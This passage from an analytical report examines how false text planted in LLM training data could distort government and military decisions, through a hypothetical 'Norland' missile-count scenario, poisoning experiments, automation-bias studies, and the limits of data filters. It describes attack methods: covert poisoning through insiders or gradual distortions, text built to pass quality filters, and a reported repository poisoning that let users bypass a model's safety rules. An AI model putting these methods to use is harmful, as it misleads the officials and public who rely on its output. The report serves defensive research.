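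One possible reason is that the false statements used only five sentence patterns, so the models may have learned the wording better than the fact. If so, Norland's reworded articles might influence decisions more than these drills did.

In other ways the experiment was much harsher than a real campaign. False text made up about 35% of the text in this training for the two smallest Qwen models, which were trained on it three times. The share of false text on each topic is more plausible outside a laboratory. There were 1,000 false sentences about each country and 465 true ones, or 68% false, which Norland might achieve in a data void. Raising the number of false sentences to 4,000 increased the effect in all six retested models, but the false card still won less than a fifth of the games in each.

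### Facts that pass the test

A model can also give the right answer in a direct test and still lead the program to the wrong card. With 500 false sentences per country, the two smallest models each favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three training runs). Anyone who tested only the answer would judge those 15 cases safe, but they accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model's pick moved from the true card to the false one, and 12 of the 18 such boards for the next smallest. Two truthfully trained copies differed in this way on only about 3 boards for the smallest model and 1.5 for the next.

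The direct test misses the change because it records only which capital is more probable. For the facts that passed in the smallest model, the right capital was about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one after true training. After false training, it was only about 1.16 times as probable, which still counts as a pass. Shifts from the true card to the false one rose nearly as much for facts that passed (6.1 points) as for facts that failed (6.6 points), although 11 countries per run are too few to measure the difference well.

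Errors can spread to cards that nobody planted, too. Suppose that, on the four questions that separate Paris from Berlin, a model sides with each of them twice. The table shows one possible set of questions:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers for Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Right answers for Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
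| Right answers for Madrid | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| The model's answers | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The model's answers differ from each city's pattern in two places. If the model also gets question 4 wrong, Madrid becomes the best match, although no training sentence called it the capital of France.

The smallest model's errors fit this explanation. Its accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions that separate the true capital from the false one, but rose slightly on the others. Gemma's errors fit less well, because in a separate run with fewer false sentences it did worse on both kinds of question. The false training may have damaged its general ability to answer such questions.

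General exams are unlikely to reveal a planted falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu trained the Qwen3.5 model on the false claim that the spleen is on the right side of the body, and it preferred the false answer on all 12 of their questions about the organ's position. Yet on MMLU, a widely used exam with 14,042 questions, it answered both questions about the spleen's location correctly. Its total score was only 0.2 points below that of a copy trained on the truth.

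The wording of a request can also determine whether a lie affects the result. When researchers asked models trained on false capitals for the currency or continent of a country's capital, only one of 231 answers matched the false city. When they told the models to name the capital first, 63 answers matched. One model named Berlin as Chile's capital and then gave the euro as the currency, though it gave the Chilean peso when asked for the currency alone. An analyst who asks for the missile count before the recommendation may therefore lead the model to base its recommendation on Norland's figure, but the analyst will see the figure and can check it.

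### The Australian bushfires

Propaganda usually includes a story as well as a number. Tian and Rizoiu therefore also used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales reported that 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. In the posts, this became more than 180 arrests for arson.

The researchers trained one version of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on the false posts, a second on corrected copies of those posts, and a third on neutral text. (They call the model Qwen3.5 in the main text but Qwen2.5 in the appendix.) The false passages made up 1.76% of the training text, a far smaller share than in the game. The researchers trained each version three separate times and had it write summaries, opinions and public briefings in response to 12 prompts.

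| Training | All answers asserting arson arrests | Public briefings asserting them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 7 of 9 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 0 of 9 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 0 of 9 |

Thirteen of the 15 false assertions came in answers to the ten prompts that didn't mention arson. An official who asked only for a short account of the fires could therefore have received the arson story. The numbers are small, though, and they varied considerably across the three runs on false posts, which produced 2, 5 and 8 false assertions in 12 answers each.

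Only seven of the 15 assertions gave the number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a search for the planted number would have missed more than half of them. To find out which part of the posts taught the story, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately:

| Wording of the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
| --- | --- | --- |
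| 24 people charged | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people charged | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Models learned the story from the wording, whichever number came with it. Norland could exploit this by surrounding its figure with claims that its missile force is small and badly maintained. Even if a model didn't retain the figure of 40, its answer to the analyst might still be that the threat is minor.

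The researchers also tested decisions that depend on the number alone. They asked the models how many people faced charges and checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure is 24, which is below both thresholds. About a quarter of the way through training on the false posts, the models gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies, and 78 of the 96 resulting decisions were wrong. By the end, only three replies gave 183, but 86 decisions were wrong because many replies now gave 133, which is also above both thresholds. Similarly, a government that buys interceptors only if Norland has more than 100 missiles would make the same mistake whether its assistant reported 40 or 60.

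Models trained on neutral text instead of the false posts still got 68 of the 96 decisions wrong, so the posts did not cause most of those 86 errors. Without this comparison, an investigator would have blamed the posts for mistakes that a small model makes anyway. Models trained on corrected posts got 48 decisions wrong, and no version gave the true figure of 24 at the end of training.

### Decisions after the fact is corrected

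Further training on other text may not remove a planted falsehood that a developer has discovered. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, the models began their answers with the planted false capital more often after such training, on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

Training on the true facts worked better for direct questions, but the program's choices were unexpectedly poor afterwards. The researchers had first replaced every true sentence about the target countries with a false one. After the correction, the models favoured the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, but the program picked the right card on only 10.8% of boards, compared with 12.5% expected from choosing at random among eight cards. When the models had originally been trained on true sentences and received the same correction, the program picked the right card on 88.4% of boards.

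In this case, the attempted correction damaged decisions far more than the lie had. The lie was mostly gone, since only 25 of 825 boards ended with the false capital. But the corrected models now answered "true" to about half of the questions, whatever the right answer was, so their answers gave the program almost no useful information. Before the correction, the program had used the models' answers to reach the right card on 81% to 94% of boards.

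The damage was much smaller when the false sentences appeared alongside true ones, as they usually would on the web. Accuracy then fell from 88.8% to 82.7% during correction, and truthfully trained models did not consistently do better or worse. The severe collapse also comes from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers started with nine combinations of model and subject but excluded six because at least one truthful version could not play the game well enough. In two of the other three, correction also pushed some truthful models below the required accuracy.

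The models did better when the prompt included the right information. When prompts explained the difference between criminal charges and other legal action, none of the 12 answers from models trained on false bushfire claims stated that people had been arrested for arson, though three still gave a wrong number of charges. In a small trial with one corrected capital model, stating the true capital in the prompt raised the number of correct cards from 43 of 55 to all 55.

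### Errors that a task leaves uncorrected

A model that never learned Norland's lie may still fail to correct it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside routine work requests. Depending on the model, 19% to 90% of the claims it corrected when they appeared alone went uncorrected inside a request. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they appeared alone and 10.0% inside requests, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99.0% and 68.3%.

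The requests also discouraged unsolicited comments, so the models were partly following instructions when they stayed silent. But people at work often give such instructions. If the analyst asks for "a purchase plan against Norland's 40 missiles, table only", a model may produce the table even though it would have disputed the figure if asked about it directly.

An error can also go unnoticed because the first decision doesn't depend on it. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of AI agents medical and disaster-response problems in which one agent held misleading information and the team's shared notes contained false facts. The teams solved 64.7% of the problems but identified the misleading source only 14.3% of the time. When models later wrote broader clinical plans from notes that still contained errors, 43% of the plans were inconsistent with plans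 based on accurate notes. Similarly, a false missile count in a ministry's files could have no effect on a decision about radar sites but lead to a wrong decision when someone reuses the file to plan interceptor purchases.

It isn't clear whether stronger models will show a smaller gap between their answers and their decisions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents in simple text-based worlds and found that their internal representations often held relevant information more reliably than their actions reflected it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a single inferred degree of belief usefully predicts the outputs of highly capable models, and that such predictions generally improve as models become more capable. If stronger models act more consistently on what they have learned, direct tests will become more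 informative, but a planted falsehood will also affect more of their decisions.

### Simulated battles, markets and crises

Other researchers have let models make military or financial decisions after giving them false information in the prompt. Their results are therefore better evidence about retrieval or false reports than about training.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to choose military actions in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. They then replaced part of the information with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. With 40% replaced, the decision score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. When 40% of the information was missing instead, the score fell only to 0.74, so false reports did more harm than gaps. The models tended to follow one version of events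 and ignore the contradiction, and did not become more cautious.

Three AI judges assigned the scores, and two of them (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro) were also among the leading contestants. The scenarios concern tactics, such as which targets to attack and with what forces, rather than whether to go to war. They also include conflicting reports, which a model can detect. A falsehood learned in training may come with no contradicting report, so the model would have less reason for caution.

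In financial tests, the reaction to false news depends heavily on the model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets to three models that each held 300 shares. One was a fake press release that cut the value of the company Emulex by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes in 2000. All three models sold all their shares every time they received this press release.

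The models differed on a false 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of decisions, while a model called Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions and usually replied that the news needed confirmation. When a test used the original name from the 2013 case, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and in most of its other replies it recognised the hack or called the item a hoax. Norland's missile figure would be new, so a model could not recognise it in this way.

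The rules around a model also affect how much harm false information does. In *TradeTrap* (2025), coordinated fake news lowered the returns of a trading agent that was free to adapt its strategy, while an agent with a fixed procedure kept stable returns. The false stories still influenced the second agent's decisions, but its procedure limited the losses. A ministry might similarly limit the harm from an assistant that has learned something false by capping how far one estimate can change a budget.

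Simulations of international crises are the closest tests of strategic decisions, but the published ones mostly study models without planted information. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier war game in which five models played eight countries over 14 days. All five were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tests models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. It also cites a US–China crisis game by Lamparth and colleagues in which the models' decisions depended strongly on how the scenario was framed.

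*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that some models recommend escalation much more often than others, and that models often give less aggressive advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. So if an assistant advised the neighbour to strike first, or to do nothing, Norland's text might not have influenced that advice. To isolate the effect of the missile figure, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model, one on the true count and one on the false count, and run both through an identical crisis many times.

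None of these simulations included that comparison. They also had no official who could ask where the number came from, look for a second source or reject the advice.

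## Officials and analysts who decide with AI help

The analyst in the neighbour's defence ministry could stop Norland's lie by doubting the figure of 40, checking it, or leaving it out of the briefing. Whether real analysts would do any of these depends on what they use language models for and how readily they accept a wrong answer.

### What governments use the models for

The largest deployment that a government has publicly described is GenAI.mil, an AI platform for the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department opened it in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini (War Department, 2025) and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. A senior official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them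 almost every day. Roughly 80,000 had been using generative AI when the current administration took office.

These counts are uncertain. In *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, Graham (2026) reports more users in a single week than Harper reports had ever used the platform, though the articles appeared a day apart.

Most of the uses officials describe are office work. According to Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, the military version of ChatGPT is for unclassified, document-heavy work, including planning, policy and logistics. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, describes officials using AI to draft reports to Congress. Drafting also carries risk, because a false missile count in such a report would reach legislators as the department's own statement.

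The department's launch announcement presents Gemini's connection to Google Search as a safeguard that makes answers reliable. Search can correct something false that a model learned in training. But chatbots also picked up the Pravda network's stories through search, so an analyst could get Norland's figure from a model that was never trained on it.

The official Harper quotes also said the department would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. A classified network protects analysts' questions, but a model installed there still contains whatever it learned from the public web. A former senior US official told CNN the government's in-house tools were essentially copies of commercial products, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Hé lộ sự cố Mỹ suýt tấn công tàu Trung Quốc*.

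The US military plans to use AI for more than office work. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy to speed up its use of AI and announced seven priority projects with it. One of them, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that the US military used Anthropic's tools in a major air attack on Iran. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract after the company refused to remove limits on using its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. None of these sources shows that a commander followed a model's advice on whether to use force.

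In intelligence agencies, the line between using AI to draft and using it for advice is less clear. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, promised that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but would help them draft key judgments, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Key judgments are the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment, so AI that drafts them is suggesting what to conclude, even if an analyst edits and signs them. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency has also produced an intelligence report with no human involvement, and that the CIA and Britain's MI6 were both using AI in 2024. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative.

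Civilian officials use the same kinds of tools. In a three-month trial described in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025), 20,000 UK civil servants used an assistant mainly for tasks such as drafting and summarising. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey which found that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French assistant Le Chat for a second opinion, though no public evidence connects their advice to a particular decision.

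### How readily people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too easily. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested for it in a security task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, saw a suggestion from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

The effect depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Over-reliance was highest among people who knew a little, and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, not intelligence analysts. The researchers also measured existing knowledge rather than teaching people about AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. If learning about AI does cause this pattern, a short introductory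 course could lead a ministry's sceptics to rely on it too much.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments. The first two tested 605 and 904 people, and the third tested 1,345 civil servants. None found that people followed an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because a scandal over the government's use of a discriminatory algorithm had just broken. Even an official who trusts a chatbot no more than a human expert may still trust it far too much.

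In a simulation with higher stakes, people often abandoned correct answers. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes two experiments in which more than 500 people in total decided whether briefly shown images contained enemies or civilians, and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Because the images were hard to judge, the task resembles Norland's case more closely than an easy task would. An analyst who has no idea how many missiles Norland owns has little reason to resist a confident answer.

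Experience gives people only limited protection against wrong AI advice. The clearest figures come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and some of those ratings were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
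| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the scans when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They could at least look at the scans themselves, whereas the analyst can't see Norland's missiles.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure* (Rosbach and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. AI advice improved their estimates overall, though in 7% of cases wrong advice overturned an estimate that had been right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make them more severe, because the experts moved further towards the bad advice.

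Warnings work better when they are attached to the specific answer they concern. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves. This would help the analyst only if the model expressed doubt about Norland's missiles. In the training experiments by Churina and colleagues, models mostly switched from the true answer to the false one without becoming less certain, so a model might give the analyst a planted figure without any warning.

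These experiments support the claim that people often follow wrong advice on uncertain questions. However, none of them gave security officials a falsehood that a language model had learned from planted text, and the exact rates at which people followed wrong advice would not apply to a ministry where several people read each briefing.

### One planted page, counted twice

An analyst who distrusts a single answer will look for a second source. This is good practice, but the second source is not an independent check if both depend on the same planted page.

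Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that Norland has fewer than 100 missiles. Two reports then say that it does, and each report is four times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. The calculation is simplest in odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if true / chance of the report if false)

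A 20% chance means odds of 20/80, or 1/4. The first report multiplies those odds by 4, which raises them to 1/1, or a 50% chance. How much the second report adds depends on where it came from.

| Origin of the two reports | Odds | Chance that the claim is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two independent sources | 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4 | 80% |
| One page, which both reports repeat | 1/4 × 4 × 1 = 1 | 50% |
| One page that Norland would have planted either way | 1/4 × 1 × 1 = 1/4 | 20% |

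In the last row, the reports give the analyst no evidence, because the page would exist whether Norland had 40 missiles or 400. The probability that the claim is true can even fall below 20%. If Norland publishes low figures mainly when its true stock is high, so that the page is four times as likely to exist when the claim is false, the probability drops to about 6%.

In practice the analyst won't know which row applies. Suppose a source reports the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, and there is an even chance that the second source just copied the first. The two reports together are then six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, compared with sixteen times for independent reports, and the probability that the claim is true is 60%. Suspicion of planting matters more. For a single page, an even chance that Norland would have planted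 the claim whether or not it was true lowers the probability from 50% to 27%.

AI assistants make it harder to see when several sources depend on a single origin. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes how Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation, spreads a story. A fake witness tells it, minor blogs and Telegram channels repeat it in several languages, and careless Western outlets pick it up without mentioning where it started. An AI summary of those outlets can then make the invented story look as if many sources confirm it.

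Asking several chatbots may not help either. Lopez suggests that with three models on GenAI.mil, users can get "a first, second and third opinion". If the three opinions were independent and each as informative as the reports above, they would raise the analyst's estimate from 20% to 94%. But if all three relied on the same blog, the estimate should still be 50% at most. Models from different companies often learn from overlapping web data, and their searches can return the same pages.

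A Chinese state television investigation, which the Cipher Brief also describes, deliberately produced this kind of false agreement. Researchers used a commercial tool to post fake reviews across the web for the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that didn't exist. Within hours, chatbots were recommending it. Such tools cost between about $520 and $4,765 for three months, so even a small government could afford one. The speed suggests that the chatbots found the reviews through web search rather than training, but a user comparing their answers would have been misled either way.

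People who check an AI's answer can also repeat the error. Hershkovitz points out that analysts and AI systems draw on many of the same public sources, including Wikipedia. An analyst who checks a chatbot's answer against an encyclopedia entry may be reading the same page the model was trained on.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report produced with AI nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.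 The analyst then had AI turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

Recipients treated the AI's conclusion as ordinary intelligence. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the Chinese ship when officials looked more closely, found that AI had produced the conclusion, and stopped the operation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources. The article's summary attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while others attribute it to the chatbot.

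Nobody has reported that planted text caused the error. The chatbot may have made the claim up, which is how The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes it. The case is still the best public evidence about the last steps of a planted-text attack, because a chatbot's false claim got into an official document and caused armed forces to move. Sources told CNN that comparable errors had happened before.

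The standard format would also help a planted claim, because readers couldn't tell that a chatbot had reached the conclusion and had no reason to give it extra scrutiny. Mixing public text with secret intercepts could make a falsehood from the open web look as though secret intelligence supported it.

Nuclear launch decisions could be affected in a similar way. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in the sensors and intelligence systems around nuclear command could create false confidence in the information leaders receive. Keeping a human in charge of the launch decision does not remove that risk.

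### The cases offered as precedents

Hershkovitz's memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies presents four "prominent real-world" cases of data poisoning. Two were research, and none involved a strategic decision.

| Case | What happened | Attack or research? | Strategic decision? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users taught a Microsoft chatbot to post racist messages | Attack | No |
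| Wikipedia and LAION, 2023 | Researchers measured how an outsider could poison two kinds of dataset | Research | No |
| Pravda network | Websites spread pro-Kremlin stories on a huge scale | Real campaign, with no proven effect on what models learned | None known |
| Warfarin dosing, 2018 | Researchers corrupted the data behind a model that predicts drug doses | Research | No |

Tay learned from its conversations with the public while it was running. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, because the problem was obvious. An error that obvious would not help Norland, which needs one that nobody notices.

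The memorandum's introduction to the four cases attributes the Wikipedia and LAION case to "technically sophisticated adversaries", but its description of that case names researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. Those researchers, Carlini and colleagues, did not poison either resource.

Hershkovitz reports that 44 language editions of Wikipedia contain more than 1,900 links to Pravda network sites, about four-fifths of them in Russian and Ukrainian. The links show that the network's material reached a source that developers use. The memorandum also states that the operation successfully poisons AI training data, but tests of chatbots that can search the web cannot establish this.

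In the warfarin study, corrupted data changed the recommended dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93%, and the wrong dose of warfarin can kill. But no patient received these doses, and the model was a linear regression, a simple statistical formula with far fewer parameters than a language model. The researchers also calculated which false records would do the most damage, while someone who publishes false web pages can only guess which ones will affect a model.

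The memorandum also states that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to contractors and companies aligned with states. It cites academic and technical papers for this claim, but no incident reports.

Its strategic argument doesn't depend on these cases. Hershkovitz argues that many agencies adapt the same few public models, so one poisoned model could distort the work of all of them at once, in a way no single sector could detect by itself. He adds that suspicion alone does damage, because leaders who distrust their tools may decide more slowly or stop using them. If so, Norland could falsely claim to have poisoned a model and leave the neighbour's ministry searching for a falsehood that isn't there. Both arguments are plausible, but neither rests on a documented example.

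Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that the text let users bypass the model's safety rules. If the account is right, one person with no inside access changed how a commercial model behaved. However, their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, and the reported effect was to let users bypass safety rules, not to make the model give false information.

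In the Breaking Defense opinion article *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, analyst Mark Ginsberg warns that the US military is concentrating on detecting fake images while adversaries poison the models that analysts rely on. He writes that it is unclear whether the Defense Department has encountered this problem in its own systems, but that civilian researchers have documented it repeatedly.

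Ginsberg overstates what the researchers found. DFRLab found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, but the text that a Meta model could reproduce came from RT and a Chinese press release, not from Pravda. The UK AI Security Institute's experiment used 250 poisoned documents that the researchers had made themselves. Ginsberg's claim that ordinary restrictions on reporting affect what models learn is better supported, and he includes restrictions imposed by Israel, the Gulf states and the United States as well as Iran.

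### No public case, and what that means

No public source traces a strategic decision to false information that an adversary planted in training data. The ship incident nearly ended in a wrong decision, but nobody has connected it to planted text. Nobody has connected a decision to the Pravda network either, although it is a real disinformation campaign.

The argument for reassurance is that if planted text were regularly causing governments to make major mistakes, someone would probably have found an example by now. Secrets of this kind do leak. CNN learned of the ship within months, although the incident was embarrassing and involved classified intelligence. Many journalists and researchers are also looking for the effects of the millions of articles that pro-Kremlin sites have published.

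The opposing argument is that such a case would be very hard to recognise. An investigator would have to learn that an official had relied on a chatbot, identify the model and its answer, show that the answer came from training rather than a web search or a guess, find the planted text among trillions of words, and show that the official would otherwise have decided differently. In the ship case, CNN couldn't determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. Governments classify their decision records, developers keep their training data private, and the adversary has good reason to stay silent.

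Norland's lie would be harder to notice than the error about the ship. When officials launch aircraft because of a report of nuclear components, they have a reason to check it at the last minute. When a ministry leaves interceptors out of its budget because of a low missile count, nothing prompts a similar check. If a war later exposed the mistake, the inquiry might blame weak intelligence and never ask about the chatbot.

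People can also wrongly blame AI at first. After a US missile strike on an Iranian school early in 2026, critics blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and others with knowledge of the campaign blamed people. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a later investigation, which found that staff had missed an analyst's note and that computer systems had failed to share information. It would have been a mistake to count the strike as a case of poisoned AI.

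The lack of known cases is more reassuring if a real case would be likely to become public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts with a 20% belief that at least one such decision has already happened. If the public would hear of a case 80% of the time, hearing of none should lower that belief to about 5%. If the public would hear of it only 10% of the time, the belief should fall only to about 18%. The lower chance of discovery seems closer to the truth for a quiet decision like the one by Norland's neighbour, and the higher one for a decision that moves armed forces.

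The record is also short. GenAI.mil launched only in December 2025, and most of its users joined in 2026. A planted claim needs time to reach a model, influence a decision and then be discovered, so even frequent poisoning might not have produced a publicly known case yet. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, but it also gives no reason to believe that hidden cases exist.

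The Cipher Brief describes a Bloomberg investigation of 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under Western sanctions. The documents describe "Project 2026", a plan to create encyclopedia-like sites, media outlets and fake think tanks that would determine AI systems' later answers about the war in Ukraine. This is better evidence of intent to plant text for AI models than the Pravda network's poor web design, though a firm that sells influence may exaggerate what it can achieve.

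### A proposal that the United States do it

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that the United States secretly poison the training data of adversaries such as China and Russia. The article gives his personal views, not government policy, and describes no actual operation. Hershkovitz nevertheless cites it among the sources for the claim that governments already use data poisoning.

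Conti would treat the poisoning as covert action under Title 50 of the US Code. The president would have to approve it formally and Congress would have to be notified, but the government would not acknowledge its role. He would target military systems used for reconnaissance, targeting and command. For example, an enemy drone might fail to recognise an American vehicle. He considers an agent inside the adversary's laboratory or supply chain the most effective method, but also the riskiest. Small distortions that build up gradually would be harder to detect than a sudden change.

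He concedes that poisoning could make errors more likely but could not guarantee them. Even so, he expects it to benefit the attacker if it makes commanders distrust their own systems and fall back on slower human judgment. Hershkovitz fears the same loss of trust.

Conti acknowledges several risks. Adversaries could retaliate, and he considers the United States particularly exposed because its military relies on open, commercial and foreign data. If a poisoned system killed civilians, its owner could blame Washington. The practice could also reduce trust in AI everywhere. To limit the harm, he would borrow principles from the law of armed conflict, including the rule that attacks must distinguish military from civilian targets, although he doesn't think that law strictly applies in peacetime.

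That rule would be hard to follow with text on the public web. An agent in a Chinese laboratory can corrupt a single military dataset, but any crawler can collect a false claim from a blog. An American operation that planted lies online for Chinese models to learn would also expose ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to them, along with the Pentagon staff who use those models.

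## Defences and how well they have been tested

Norland's neighbour can't stop Norland from publishing the blogs, and it controls only the last steps by which their content reaches its own briefing. AI developers control most of the earlier steps. Hershkovitz concludes that no single layer of defence can reliably prevent poisoning, so a defence ministry needs to know which kinds of planted text each layer would miss.

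### Source lists and quality filters

A developer can discard every page from known propaganda sites before training. DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl so that developers can do this. But this filtering does little once other sites copy the text, as Waight and colleagues found with Chinese state media. It would also miss Norland's blogs until someone discovered who owned them.

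Quality filters don't depend on knowing who owns a page, but they assess its form. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues copied the page layout of a trap for AI crawlers and filled it with incoherent machine-generated text. FineWeb's filters passed 91.9% of the pages when each paragraph ended with a full stop, and 16.4% when the full stops were removed.

They found the same weakness in filters for computer code. StarCoder2's public filters kept 93.6% of the deliberately faulty code from the Poison Fountain service, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The share of Poison Fountain code that contained errors was about two-thirds both before and after filtering.

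Filters can catch poison that looks strange. *Winter Soldier* (2025) tested crafted training text with no attempt to disguise it, and a standard quality classifier rated all of it low quality. Norland's staff write ordinary prose, without the oddities that such a classifier could detect. A filter that removes hard-to-predict text might even keep more of the planted text than of ordinary web text, since Poison Fountain's articles were more predictable than typical FineWeb pages.

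A developer could ask another language model to check whether each page is true. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same definitions of an error that their human checkers had used. The models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.92. A model checking Norland's blogs may also have no better source on the missiles, or may already have learned the false figure.

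Software that looks for unusual examples has also done badly on the smaller datasets used in post-training. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 harmless ones, and most of the filters it tried found none of the poison. The best scored 0.378 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if a filter finds all the poison and flags nothing else. The poisoned examples were meant to make a model leak private data, so the result may not apply to false claims.

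Even a very accurate filter lets some text through. Banerjee and Aarne imagine one that catches 99.9% of planted documents, and an adversary who needs 250 to survive:

documents needed = 250 / (1 − 0.999) = 250,000

In their example of a training set of 100 trillion tokens, that would be only 0.00029% of the text. They conclude that filters alone can't keep out enough poisoned text. But the filter would still force an attacker to plant a thousand times as many documents. If a false claim takes 2,000 to 10,000 documents, as in Slocum and colleagues' experiment, Norland would have to get 2 million to 10 million articles about its missiles into the data before filtering. The Pravda network publishes roughly 4 million articles a year on all subjects. A filter that good would be a serious obstacle to Norland, but the tests above suggest that current filters are far less effective.

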